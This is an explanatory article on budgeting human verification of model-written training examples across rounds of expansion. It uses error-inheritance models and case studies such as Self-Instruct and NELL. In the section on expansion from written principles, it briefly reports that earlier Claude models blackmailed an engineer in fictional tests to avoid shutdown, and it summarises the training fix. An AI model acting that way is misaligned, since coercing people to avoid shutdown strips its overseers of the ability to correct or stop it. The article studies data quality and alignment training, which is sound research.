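# Allocating a limited human verification budget across rounds of example expansion

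## How a set of examples is expanded in rounds, and what human checks are for

Training or testing an AI system for its behaviour requires examples of the desired behaviour, often thousands. Each example contains a request, the desired response and, in many collections, the reason for that response. Because people write good examples slowly, example expansion uses a language model to produce more. People write and verify a small *seed set*, the model writes new examples patterned on the seeds, and the new examples that pass inspection serve as patterns for more. Each pass of writing and checking is a *round*.

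Expansion soon produces more examples than anyone can read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that machine-written data inherits errors even when its seeds come from people, which is one reason people still steer, filter or revise it. But they can do this for only a fraction of the examples. A wrong example that they miss becomes a pattern for others, so errors can grow from round to round. The verification budget is the number of examples people have time to check, and a team has to decide how large it must be and where to use it.

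### One round, step by step

To begin a round, a script draws one or more of the accepted examples, places them in a prompt, and asks the model for a new example of the same kind. The example that served as the pattern is the *parent*, the new one is its *child*, and all examples later derived from an example are its *descendants*.

Automatic filters then check the whole batch. They easily remove duplicates and malformed items, but judging content is harder. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) have a model write each mathematics question with its answer, then solve the question afresh several times. The filter drops the item if the majority answer differs from the original. Open-ended requests have no answer to compare, so the filter instead uses scores from a reward model, a second model trained to rate responses. Most examples of behaviour are open-ended. Even in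 programming, where a test can run the code, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that human annotators found substantial blind spots in model-written tests.

People review some of the examples that pass the filters. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool for testing automatic graders in which reviewers can accept, edit or reject each generated item, and reviewers in an expansion loop have the same options. The examples they approve or correct join the pool, along with all the examples that passed the filters but that no one reviewed. An example accepted into the pool may therefore be unverified, and most of those accepted in a late round are.

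A case from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for model behaviour, can serve as a seed example. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A compliant response writes the plan and mentions that the industry is heavily regulated, while a violating response first asks the user to justify the venture ethically. The reason given to a generator might be that the business is lawful and the user asked for a plan, so the response should provide one.

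Suppose a model writes two children from this seed. In the good one, a user who wants to open a betting shop asks for a first-year budget, and the response provides one, including licence fees, without moralizing. In the other, the tobacco founder asks what objections a public-health group is likely to raise at a hearing, and the response offers sales forecasts and says that ethical questions fall outside a business plan. The model has wrongly taken the reason to be "leave ethics out". Both children involve a lawful trade and have a businesslike tone, so a hurried reviewer could pass both.

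If the hearing example seeds the next round, its child might show an importer of spirits who asks about the health case against his product and gets a paragraph on profit margins. This child passes a *check against parent*, in which a reviewer compares it only with the example it came from, because it follows that example faithfully. It fails a *check against intent*, which judges it by the behaviour that people want. Checking against the parent is usually quicker because the reviewer has the parent at hand, but it can't catch flaws that the child copies from the parent.

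### Self-Instruct

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early example of expanding a small seed set. It aimed to teach GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to follow instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks to start the pool. At each step, a script drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list. The model then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. A filter admitted an instruction only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already in the pool, and it removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which the model could not handle. The loop ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 input-output pairs, for about $600 in model fees.

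No person checked examples while the loop ran. Afterwards one of the paper's authors rated a random sample of 200 instructions with one instance each:

| Question | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all the parts valid? | 54% |

Nearly half the sample therefore had at least one error. The 54% figure is rough, because a sample of 200 cases has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way and a single rater from the project did the judging. The overview *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* reports a similar result for Unnatural Instructions, a dataset that other researchers grew from 15 human-written examples in the same month. In that audit, 56.5% of 200 samples were correct. Of the 87 faulty ones, 43 had a wrong output,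 35 had an input that did not fit, and 9 had an incomprehensible instruction.

In Self-Instruct, 46% of examples were faulty, but most of the errors must have been new rather than carried over from earlier rounds. Only instructions went back into the prompt, and three quarters of each prompt came from the human seeds. The model always worked from a fixed set of seed tasks when it wrote inputs and outputs, so a wrong output never served as a pattern for another. In a loop that feeds back complete examples, including responses and reasons, wrong outputs can become patterns for later ones.

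Training on the faulty data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the wrong examples had the right format or were partly correct. But when they trained on outputs rewritten by a stronger model instead, human raters judged the result 10% better. This tolerance for error may not extend far to examples of behaviour. GPT-3 had to learn what answering an instruction looks like, and a model can learn that even from clumsy answers. The tobacco founder's hearing example has the right format, but a model trained on it would learn the wrong rule.

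### Expansion from written principles

Developers now also grow examples from a document of principles. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a new version of Claude's "constitution", a long text on how Claude should think and behave. Claude uses it to write training conversations, write responses in line with its values, and rank possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method in detail, prompted by earlier models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

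Their remedy was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude first lists principles from the constitution that are relevant to the fault. It proposes types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type, then writes the user's message from the scenario. It revises the message to sound more natural and drafts a response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Finally, a new instance of Claude rewrites the response to fit the constitution more closely. This final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the model trained on the data misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% for the full process. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

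In the same work, training on roughly 10,000 conversations in which the assistant did not take the unethical option lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. A reviewer who checks only the action can therefore approve an example that lacks the ethical reasoning, which accounted for most of the reduction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline that filters both the answers and the reasoning for consistency with a constitution.

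According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), it is common practice to split one text into separate values, then generate and filter many varied documents for each. This has an advantage over a loop that generates new examples from earlier ones, because the model can consult the original text at every stage. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) links self-reinforcing errors to training that recycles a model's output without a persistent outside signal. A source text such as a constitution provides that signal, up to a point. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which adapts the Anthropic recipe, uses a single model as generator, rewriter and scorer. If that model misreads a principle, the misreading can shape the draft, survive the rewriting and still earn a high score.

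In the process Kutasov and colleagues describe, people write guidance for the generator at this stage. The guidance lists faults that recur across the samples: system prompts that too often open with "You are", users who introduce themselves by name, and messages that are tidier and fuller than what real people write. Someone evidently read many samples to compile that list and improve the instructions for the next batch, but Kutasov and colleagues describe no human check of individual examples.

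### Three uses of a check

A human check can remove an error, measure how many errors there are, or teach the generator or the filter to do better. A reviewer who finds that the hearing example is wrong can correct or delete it, so that it seeds nothing further. The author who rated 200 Self-Instruct outputs was measuring errors. The rating didn't change the tens of thousands of other examples, but it gave readers a measure of the set's quality. Reviewers can teach through guidance like Anthropic's or through labels used to train a filter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends teaching in general terms, with reviewers flagging problem patterns in the output and the team refining the generation procedure in response.

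All these checks draw on the same reviewers' hours, but each purpose calls for different examples. To remove as many errors as possible, reviewers should read the examples that seem most likely to be wrong, or those that will have the most descendants. Checks on examples chosen this way are *targeted checks*. Measurement requires a *random audit*, in which every example has a known probability of selection. If reviewers read 200 examples that a filter has marked as doubtful and find 60 wrong, the 30% error rate applies only to the doubtful examples. A random audit also gives an estimate for the rest, but reviewers spend many hours on examples that turn out to be fine.

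When human checks are used for teaching, a reviewer has to write down what is wrong and why, which takes longer than giving a verdict, and training a filter requires good examples as well as bad ones. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training a model over ten rounds with only 9,000 labelled examples. Of these, 5,000 served as seeds. The other 4,000, close to half, were human ratings from 0 to 10 used to train the filter, an automatic judge that picks the best responses. The judge did all the selection in the later rounds.

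The uses of human checks overlap. When a random audit finds a wrong example, the team can also correct it and add the reviewer's note to the guidance for the next round. But testing a filter on the labels it was trained on overstates its performance, so a team that wants an accurate estimate has to set some labels aside. No single choice of examples to check is best for both removal and measurement.

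### The running example

Suppose a team starts with a seed set of 100 verified examples and runs five rounds of expansion. The model writes three children from each accepted example, so the rounds contain 300, 900, 2,700, 8,100 and 24,300 examples, 36,300 in all. The team has time for 1,200 human checks, which take 100 hours at five minutes each. Checking every generated example would take 3,025 hours.

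To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation assumes that all 100 seeds are correct and that every child has one parent, from the round just before (Self-Instruct, by contrast, drew on the whole pool). Reviewers correct the wrong examples they find instead of deleting them, so the rounds keep their size. The calculation also assumes that a correct parent produces a wrong child 5% of the time, which is favourable compared with Self-Instruct, where 46% of examples were faulty.

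| Term | Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | T | How many times the team repeats the loop | 5 |
| Fan-out | k | New examples written from each accepted example | 3 |
| Fresh error rate | ε | Chance that a child of a correct parent is wrong | 5% |
| Inheritance rate | h | Chance that a child of a wrong parent is wrong | left open |
| Verification rate | v | Share of a round's examples that people check | 3.3% if equal in all rounds |
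| Detection rate | s | Chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong example recognises it as wrong | left open |
| Error share | e_t | Fraction of round t's examples still wrong after checking | e_0 = 0 for the seeds |
| Tolerance | τ | Largest error share that the user will accept | the user's choice |
| Failure probability | δ | Accepted chance that a statistical guarantee does not hold | the user's choice |

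In round 1, all 300 examples have correct parents, so on average 15 of them are wrong. If people check the whole round (v = 1) and recognise four in five of the wrong examples (s = 0.8), they correct 12 and miss 3, leaving an error share e_1 of 3/300, or 1%. Each of the 3 missed examples will have 120 descendants by the end of round 5 (3 in round 2, then 9, 27 and 81 in the following rounds). The number of wrong descendants depends on h.

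The budget would cover every example in rounds 1 and 2 but none after that. If the team instead spread the checks at random over all 36,300 examples, it would find about 60 of some 1,815 wrong examples, assuming an error share of 5% throughout and reviewers who miss nothing. Using checks to improve guidance could in principle achieve more. If guidance written after round 2 lowered the fresh error rate from 5% to 4%, rounds 3 to 5 would contain about 351 fewer fresh errors, provided that their parent examples were correct. But the team would need further checks to measure whether the rate had fallen.

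## Estimating how often errors arise and how they pass to later rounds

Some wrong examples in a round contain new mistakes, and others repeat a mistake from their parent. A correction in round 1 prevents many later errors if children usually inherit their parents' mistakes, but fixes little more than one example if they rarely do. A team therefore needs to estimate both the fresh error rate ε and the inheritance rate h before it can plan its checks.

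### From one round to the next

Suppose that a share e_(t−1) of the previous round is still wrong after checking. When the generator writes round t, a share 1 − e_(t−1) of the new examples have a correct parent, and each of these is wrong with probability ε. The other new examples have a wrong parent, and each of them is wrong with probability h. Before anyone checks round t, its expected share of wrong examples is

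(1 − e_(t−1))ε + e_(t−1)h = ε + (h − ε)e_(t−1)

People then check a share v of the round at random and recognise a wrong example with probability s. They catch any given wrong example with probability sv, and they correct it. The error share after checking is therefore

**e_t = (1 − sv)(ε + (h − ε)e_(t−1))**

The factor 1 − sv is the share of wrong examples that survive the checks. Inside the brackets, ε is the error share the round would have if every parent were correct. The difference h − ε is the extra risk of error from a wrong parent, and multiplying it by e_(t−1) gives the error share that the previous round adds to this one. If reviewers delete wrong examples instead of correcting them, the remaining error share is slightly higher because the round has fewer examples. Deleting the 12 errors that reviewers catch in round 1 of the running example would leave 3 wrong examples among 288,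 or 1.04% instead of 1%.

The inheritance rate h can be well below 1. In a child of the faulty hearing example, the tobacco founder might ask for a delivery schedule and get one. That response is correct because the request does not trigger the flaw. But h also includes children that avoid their parent's mistake and make a new one, so it should not normally fall below ε.

With no checks and a fresh error rate of 5%, the running example develops as follows:

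| Round | Examples | Error share if h = 1 | Wrong examples | Error share if h = 0.5 | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5.0% | 15 | 5.0% | 15 |
| 2 | 900 | 9.8% | 88 | 7.3% | 65 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 14.3% | 385 | 8.3% | 223 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 18.5% | 1,502 | 8.7% | 706 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 22.6% | 5,497 | 8.9% | 2,168 |

If h = 1, every descendant of a wrong example is also wrong. The correct share is multiplied by 0.95 each round, so the error share at round t is 1 − 0.95^t, which approaches 100%. If h = 0.5, half the children of wrong parents are correct, and the error share levels off at ε/(1 − h + ε), here 9.1%, where these recoveries balance the new errors. The number of wrong examples still roughly triples each round at that point, because each round has three times as many examples as the one before.

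Light checking lowers these figures only slightly. If the team spreads its 1,200 checks evenly and reviewers recognise four in five errors, the round 5 share with h = 1 falls from 22.6% to 20.9%. The same recurrence gives the verification rate needed to keep the share below a chosen tolerance.

### A pilot for the two rates

The generator can't supply these rates itself, so people have to judge a sample. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) points out that a system that learns on its own can at best detect whether it is consistent, and its consistent answers may all be wrong.

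To estimate ε, the team randomly samples 200 of the 300 examples in round 1 and checks them against intent. The examples' parents are all verified seeds, so every error is new rather than inherited. The team would want to check many of these examples anyway, and it can correct the errors it finds.

To estimate h, the team needs parents that it knows to be wrong. It copies the seeds and plants a fault in each copy, for instance by changing the tobacco response so that it demands an ethical justification. It then generates 200 children from these copies with the usual prompt and filters, has people check them, and discards them all so that none enter the pool. Reviewers should see the two batches mixed together and without the parents. If they knew which children came from faulty parents, they might look harder for faults, and if they checked children against their parents, they would miss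 the inherited errors that the pilot is meant to count.

A sample of 200 leaves a margin of error. When a share p of n children is wrong, the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Intervals made this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated pilots.

| Result of the pilot | Estimate | 95% interval |
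|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 children of correct parents are wrong | ε = 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 100 of 200 children of wrong parents are wrong | h = 50% | 43% to 57% |
| 180 of 200 children of wrong parents are wrong | h = 90% | 85% to 93% |

The upper end of the interval for ε is more than three times its lower end, and this ratio matters more for the forecast than the interval's narrow width. With h = 0.5 and no checks, moving ε across its interval changes the round 5 error share from about 5% to 15%. With ε at 5%, moving h across its interval changes the share only from 8% to 10%. Extra pilot checks should therefore go to children of correct parents first. Checking all 300 examples in round 1 and finding 15 wrong would narrow the interval for ε to between 3.1% and 8.1%.

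These intervals are also valid only if the 200 results are independent. Children of the same parent tend to share its weaknesses, so a sample with many siblings carries less information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of children per parent and ρ is the correlation between siblings. If ρ is 0.2, twenty children from each of ten parents give only about as much information as 42 independent ones, and if the estimate of h is 50%, the true value could lie between about 35% and 65%. Two children from each of a hundred parents give about as much information as 167 independent ones.

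Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. A crude fault is easy for the generator to correct, which would make the estimate of h too low. The ten or so wrong examples from the ε sample are more realistic parents, but there are too few of them. A sensible compromise is to plant the same kinds of fault in the other seeds. If reviewers miss some errors, the estimates of both ε and h will be too low.

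The pilot uses 400 checks, a third of the budget. Half of them also correct errors in round 1. The other half only provide information, so a team that already plans to check all of round 1 might accept a rough estimate of h.

### Semantic drift in earlier systems

Errors passing to later rounds were a problem long before language models could write training examples. Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, built word lists from unannotated text and a handful of seed words for a category. Their program looked for the phrase pattern that best picked out the known members, added other words found in that pattern, and used the longer list to choose the next pattern. An outer loop kept only the most reliable new words and started again from those.

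Lists grown this way tend to move away from the meaning of their seeds, which researchers call *semantic drift*. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a list of women's first names that takes in Iris and Rose and then drifts into flowers. Both names belong on the list, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove them, but they are ambiguous. In the recurrence, they are correct parents with an unusually high fresh error rate, and the flowers they bring in then act as wrong parents. The tobacco seed is similarly ambiguous if its reason can be read as "leave ethics out", in which case rewriting the reason would help more than correcting its children one by one.

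McIntosh and Curran measured the drift with two algorithms, WMEB and BASILISK. Each collected terms from medical abstracts for ten categories, such as diseases and drugs, starting from five hand-picked seeds per category. The researchers then judged the accepted terms by hand. WMEB's precision, the share of its terms that were correct, was 90.3% for the first 200 terms, 82.3% for terms 401 to 600 and 62.0% for terms 801 to 1,000. BASILISK's precision over the same ranges was 76.3%, 67.8% and 58.3%.

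The choice of seeds also affected precision, even when all the seeds were correct. Across ten random sets, BASILISK's precision over the first 100 terms ranged from 58% to 79%, and WMEB's from 79% to 94%. A set that worked well for one algorithm did not reliably work well for the other. A pilot should therefore sample children from across the whole seed set, and its result is a poor guide to another generator or another set of seeds.

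One remedy was to grow several lists at once and forbid overlap, so that flowers added to a flower list could not then enter the list of names. Murphy and Curran tested an algorithm based on this idea in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. The approach suits categories with clear boundaries better than examples of behaviour, because one request can involve several principles.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

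The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, applied bootstrapping to the web on a large scale. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports on a 67-day run. The system began with 123 categories, such as cities, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 seed instances for each. In every iteration, several programs proposed new facts from web text, lists and tables. NELL accepted a fact if one program gave it a probability above 90% or if several programs proposed it with less confidence. The programs then retrained on everything accepted so far, and NELL never withdrew an accepted fact.

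After 66 iterations NELL held 242,453 facts. The researchers drew 100 at random from each third of the run and judged them by hand:

| Iterations | Facts accepted | Precision | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 61% to 79% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 47% to 66% |

Overall precision was 74%. The intervals for the first and last periods are far apart, so the decline in precision was real. People did very little during the run. After every ten iterations, someone spent a few minutes approving or rejecting inference rules that NELL had derived from its facts, and approved 92% of them. Carlson and colleagues planned to give the system 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, but did not do so in this run. Reviewing rules was also an odd use of the limited time, since only 1,914 facts rested on them alone.

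Carlson and colleagues trace part of the decline to mistakes that led to further mistakes. NELL had correctly accepted "cookies" as a baked good. One program then learned from web pages about browser settings that baked goods appear in the phrase "X are enabled in", and proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. A second program, which judged words by their form, agreed because the phrase ended in "cookies". NELL relied on agreement between programs to keep errors out, but both had learned from the same accepted fact. Carnegie Mellon's article *NELL* describes a domino effect of mistakes in the baked goods category after NELL added "internet cookies" to it.

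The other cause was that NELL found the easy facts first. The recurrence gives a rough idea of how much inheritance could explain. Treating each period as one round, with ε = 10% and h = 1, gives error shares of 10%, 19% and 27%. The observed shares were 10%, 29% and 43%, which suggests that fresh errors also became more common. But the samples are small, and a constant ε of 16% gives 16%, 29% and 41%, which are within all three intervals. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

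From June 2010 the team corrected facts as well. According to a statement from the project's website, reproduced by History of Information, precision was 71% after the first six months. Every few weeks, team members then spent about five minutes on each category and relation, labelling the most blatant errors, and NELL used these labels in its training. In a spot test in July, average precision was about 87%. The improvement is encouraging, but there was no comparison run without corrections, and an average over categories can differ from the share of all facts that are correct. At five minutes each, one session covering 300 categories and relations would take 25 hours.

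NELL's reading accuracy improved after this decline. Mitchell and colleagues measured it by testing versions of the system from different dates up to November 2016 on 31 categories and relations. By then the system could also drop old facts, and people had flagged 85,088 facts as wrong over its first 802 iterations.

### What the recurrence leaves out

The recurrence assumes that each child has one parent, but many generators see several examples at once. If a prompt contains eight examples and 5% of the pool is wrong, about a third of prompts contain at least one wrong example. A wrong example has less influence among correct ones, but it may still have some. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) simulates language models repeatedly writing articles from accurate and inaccurate material, and finds that the persistence of errors depends on the material available across all of a writer's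 inputs. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports that biased examples in a prompt made the generated records biased too, even when the researchers removed the instruction to imitate the examples. That experiment concerned statistical bias in tables, so it can't supply a value of h for examples of behaviour. A team whose prompts hold eight examples should estimate h by planting one faulty example among seven correct ones, to match what the generator will actually see.

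Errors also cluster by topic. Carlson and colleagues sampled 25 facts per period for each of 14 categories and relations. Record labels were 100% correct throughout, while card games fell from 40% correct to 20% to 0%, largely because of casino spam. Card games also grew fastest, from 584 accepted facts in the first period to 2,472 in the last. An average error rate can hide such a topic. In the running example, suppose that a tenth of the examples belong to a topic with a fresh error rate of 23% and the rest have a rate of 3%, which keeps the average at 5%. With h = 1, no checks and children that stay within their parent's topic, the round 5 error share is 20%, below the 22.6% in the table, but 73% of the examples in the difficult topic are wrong, compared with 14% elsewhere.

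The recurrence also assumes that the generator does not change. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested this case by having a language model rephrase its own versions of clinical notes five times. Notes from every round worked about equally well for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. Performance at assigning diagnostic codes, which depends on fine detail, declined gradually, though sometimes by a large margin. The paper contrasts this with the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 in models trained on generated data in a loop. If a team retrains its generator on the accepted examples, a wrong example can affect new ones that do not descend from it, and ε then depends on earlier errors. Correcting the example afterwards does not undo its effect on the generator.

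Finally, new examples may become harder to write well as the obvious ones run out. Mitchell and colleagues report that when NELL looked for emotions, it first found "gladness" and "loneliness" and later "incredible lightness" and "cavilingness", along with phrases that were not emotions at all. They suspect that this difficulty is inherent in the task. A generator told to avoid duplicates has a similar problem. After the betting shop and the spirits importer, it has to produce stranger businesses and finer distinctions. If the fresh error rate in the running example rises by one percentage point a round, from 5% to 9%, the round 5 error share with h = 0.5 is 14.1% instead of 8.9%, and still rising. A pilot in round 1 can't detect this, so the team has to estimate ε again in later rounds, using children of parents that reviewers have verified.

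## Setting the verification rate for a given number of rounds

A team with estimates of ε and h can work out how many checks a loop of T rounds needs, but the number depends on what the team wants to keep within bounds. For some aims, the necessary verification rate is the same for five rounds as for fifty, while for others the total number of checks grows roughly with the square of T. The table gives a rule for each of four aims, and its last column applies the rule to the running example, assuming that h = 1, that reviewers miss nothing, and that the tolerance τ and the failure probability δ are both 5%.

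| What must stay bounded | Checks needed | Effect of more rounds | Total for five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error share of every round | A share v of each round, with sv ≥ 1 − τ/(ε + τ(h − ε)) | None on the rate | 17,700 |
| Wrong descendants of one missed error | A share v of each round, with sv > 1 − 1/(kh) | None on the rate | 24,200 |
| Error share of every round, with a guarantee from checks against intent | About ln(T/δ)/τ per round | Number per round grows with the logarithm of T | 460 |
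| Error share of the last round, with a guarantee from checks against parent | About T ln(T/δ)/τ per round | Total grows slightly faster than T² | 2,300 |

The fixed rates require many reviews because reviewers have to find and correct a large part of the errors in every round. The guarantees require far fewer, but reviewing a sample of a hundred examples corrects very few errors. It can only show that a round was already good enough, and only if reviewers find nothing wrong in the sample.

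### A constant rate for the error share

The recurrence e_t = (1 − sv)(ε + (h − ε)e_(t−1)) settles at the level where one round has the same error share as the next. Setting both shares to e* and solving gives

e* = (1 − sv)ε / (1 − (1 − sv)(h − ε))

A loop that starts from correct seeds approaches this level from below, so every round stays within the tolerance if e* is at most τ. Rearranging that condition gives the necessary rate:

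**sv ≥ 1 − τ/(ε + τ(h − ε))**

The number of rounds does not appear in the formula because checking returns the share of wrong examples to the same level in every round. For example, suppose that ε = τ = 5%, h = 1, and 5% of one round is wrong. The children of these wrong examples are all wrong and make up 5% of the next round. Fresh errors among the other children add 4.75%, so 9.75% of the new examples are wrong before checking. Reviewers must correct 49% of the errors to bring the share back to 5%. With h = 0.5, the share before checking is 7.25%, and correcting 31% of the errors is enough.

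These percentages are values of sv, the share of all wrong examples that reviewers catch. If reviewers recognise only four in five of the wrong examples they see (s = 0.8), they have to check 61% of each round when h = 1 and 39% when h = 0.5. Missed errors also limit the tolerance a team can set. With the same s and h = 1, the error share settles at 1.2% even if people check every example, so no verification rate can keep a long loop within 1%.

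A short loop needs slightly less checking, because its error share does not have time to reach e*. For ε = τ = 5%, the smallest constant values of sv are:

| Number of rounds | h = 1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37% | 25% |
| 3 | 45% | 29% |
| 5 | 48% | 31% |
| No limit | 49% | 31% |

A single round needs no checks because its fresh error rate already equals the tolerance. The required verification rate hardly changes from the third round on, so a team that can't decide between five rounds and ten can plan for the same rate.

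Uncertainty about ε has a larger effect. The pilot's 95% interval for ε was 2.7% to 9.0%, which puts the required rate for h = 1 between 34% and 63%. A cautious team would plan for the upper end. If better guidance for the generator lowered ε to 1%, the rate would fall to 16%. A loop can run for any number of rounds without checks only if ε is at most τ(1 − h)/(1 − τ), which is 2.6% for h = 0.5 and zero for h = 1.

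Even at a constant rate, the number of checks grows each round. At 49%, the team would check about 146 examples in round 1 and 11,800 in round 5. All five rounds would take 17,700 checks and more than 1,470 hours, and a sixth round would add another 35,500 checks. With a budget of 1,200 checks and a constant rate, the team can stay within the tolerance for two rounds if h = 1 (about 450 checks) or three rounds if h = 0.5 (about 1,150 checks).

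A fixed number of checks per round eventually becomes too small if the rounds keep growing. With 240 checks in every round and reviewers who miss nothing, the verification rate falls from 80% in round 1 to 1% in round 5. If h = 1, the error share is 1% in round 1, passes 5% in round 3 and reaches 17% in round 5. Tripling the number of checks delays the decline in the verification rate by only one round.

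*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a loop in which a model generates data, a reward model filters it, and the model trains on what remains. If the loop keeps the same number of examples n in every iteration, then with probability at least 25% the model falls short of the best possible performance by at least an amount proportional to 1/√n, however many iterations it runs. If the number of examples grows, performance can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. However, the budget in this result consists of training examples, not human checks, and the shortfall comes from random noise in the updates. The theorem is another reason to doubt a constant amount per round, but it can't be used to set v.

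### When correct new examples become rare

The constant rate assumes a constant ε, but ε may rise as the obvious examples run out. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) calculates how much stricter verification must become if it does. In its model, a generator proposes candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, the accepted candidates join a collection, and the generator retrains on it. The model is meant for discoveries such as proofs and molecules, but a pool of examples grows in much the same way.

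A candidate can be valid and new, valid but already in the collection, or invalid. Let M be the chance that it is valid and new, U the chance that it is invalid, and r the chance that the verifier accepts a new valid candidate. Repeats add nothing, so the collection grows only through new valid candidates and invalid ones that the verifier accepts by mistake. To keep the invalid share of these additions at or below τ, it is enough that the verifier accepts an invalid candidate with a probability of at most

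rMτ / (U(1 − τ))

This highest tolerable false acceptance rate is proportional to M. Suppose that 5% of candidates are invalid throughout, that the tolerance is 5%, and that the verifier accepts every valid candidate:

| New and valid | Repeats | Highest tolerable false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 45% | 53% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 94% | 1.1% |

When people check only part of a round, a wrong example enters the pool with probability 1 − sv, so the last row corresponds to reviewers who catch about 99% of all wrong examples. The recurrence can also require a similarly high sv. If new valid candidates and invalid ones each make up 5% of the output, then ε rises to 50% after a filter removes the repeats, even though the generator makes no more mistakes per attempt than before. With h = 1, sv must then be 90%.

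The threshold assumes that candidates are independent draws from the generator and that the verifier's decisions on them are also independent. It also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any new valid candidate, and that each of these candidates is rare enough that it hardly ever appears twice in a batch. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it applies to the examples added in one round, not to the whole collection. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions do not capture correlated errors or the complexity of human judgement. These omissions are serious for examples of behaviour, because a reviewer who passes the faulty hearing example will probably pass others like it.

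In one version of the same paper's model, doubling the effort spent checking a candidate halves the false acceptance rate. The best effort per candidate then grows with the square root of how rare new valid candidates are, so if they become a hundred times rarer, each check should take ten times the effort. This assumes that generating a candidate takes far more effort than verifying it, but the opposite is usually true with human reviewers. Avestimehr and colleagues offer no general rule for dividing effort between generation and verification when a loop verifies only some of its candidates, because the answer depends on how well the system can rank candidates beforehand.

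### Stopping the descendants of one error

Even if the share of wrong examples stays constant, their number grows with each round. This may not matter for most faults, but if a particular mistake could do serious harm, the team may want to ensure that a single missed example cannot produce more and more copies.

A missed wrong example has k children. Each child is wrong with probability h, and each wrong child escapes correction with probability 1 − sv, so on average kh(1 − sv) wrong children enter the pool. Each of these has the same number of wrong children on average, and after j rounds the expected number of wrong descendants in the newest round is that average raised to the power j. This is a branching process, the model that mathematicians use for the survival of family names. If the average m is below 1, the line of wrong descendants is certain to die out, and its expected total size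 is m/(1 − m). If the average is above 1, the line can grow without limit. The condition for dying out is therefore

**kh(1 − sv) < 1, or sv > 1 − 1/(kh)**

With k = 3 and h = 1, reviewers have to catch more than two thirds of the wrong examples. With h = 0.5, they have to catch more than one third, and with h below one third the lines die out without any checks. The following figures are for an error missed in round 1 of the running example, with h = 1:

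| Share of wrong examples caught (sv) | Wrong children per missed error | Wrong descendants by the end of round 5 | Wrong descendants if the loop never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 120 | No limit |
| 49% | 1.54 | 13 | No limit |
| 70% | 0.9 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At a verification rate of 49%, the error share stays within 5%, but the number of wrong descendants of a typical error still grows by a factor of 1.54 each round. Because the number of examples triples, those descendants make up a shrinking share of each round. If children go wrong independently of one another, about 21% of these lines of descent die out by chance and the rest continue.

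The share of wrong examples that reviewers need to catch depends heavily on the fan-out k, even though k does not appear in the formula for the error share. With h = 1, they need to catch more than half if k = 2 and more than 90% if k = 10. A team can lower k, but it then needs more rounds to produce the same number of examples. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the wrong examples they see, even checking every example is not enough for k = 3 and h = 1. Random checks are also an inefficient way to end a line of wrong examples, since reviewers who have found one can go straight to its relatives.

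Checking two thirds of all the examples would take 24,200 checks, more than most teams could do. But a team can apply the condition to a single topic, as long as children stay within their parent's topic. If 2% of the examples are on a topic where mistakes are dangerous, that topic has 726 examples over the five rounds, and checking just over two thirds of them takes about 490 checks. The team could then accept a lower rate on other topics.

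### A guarantee for every round

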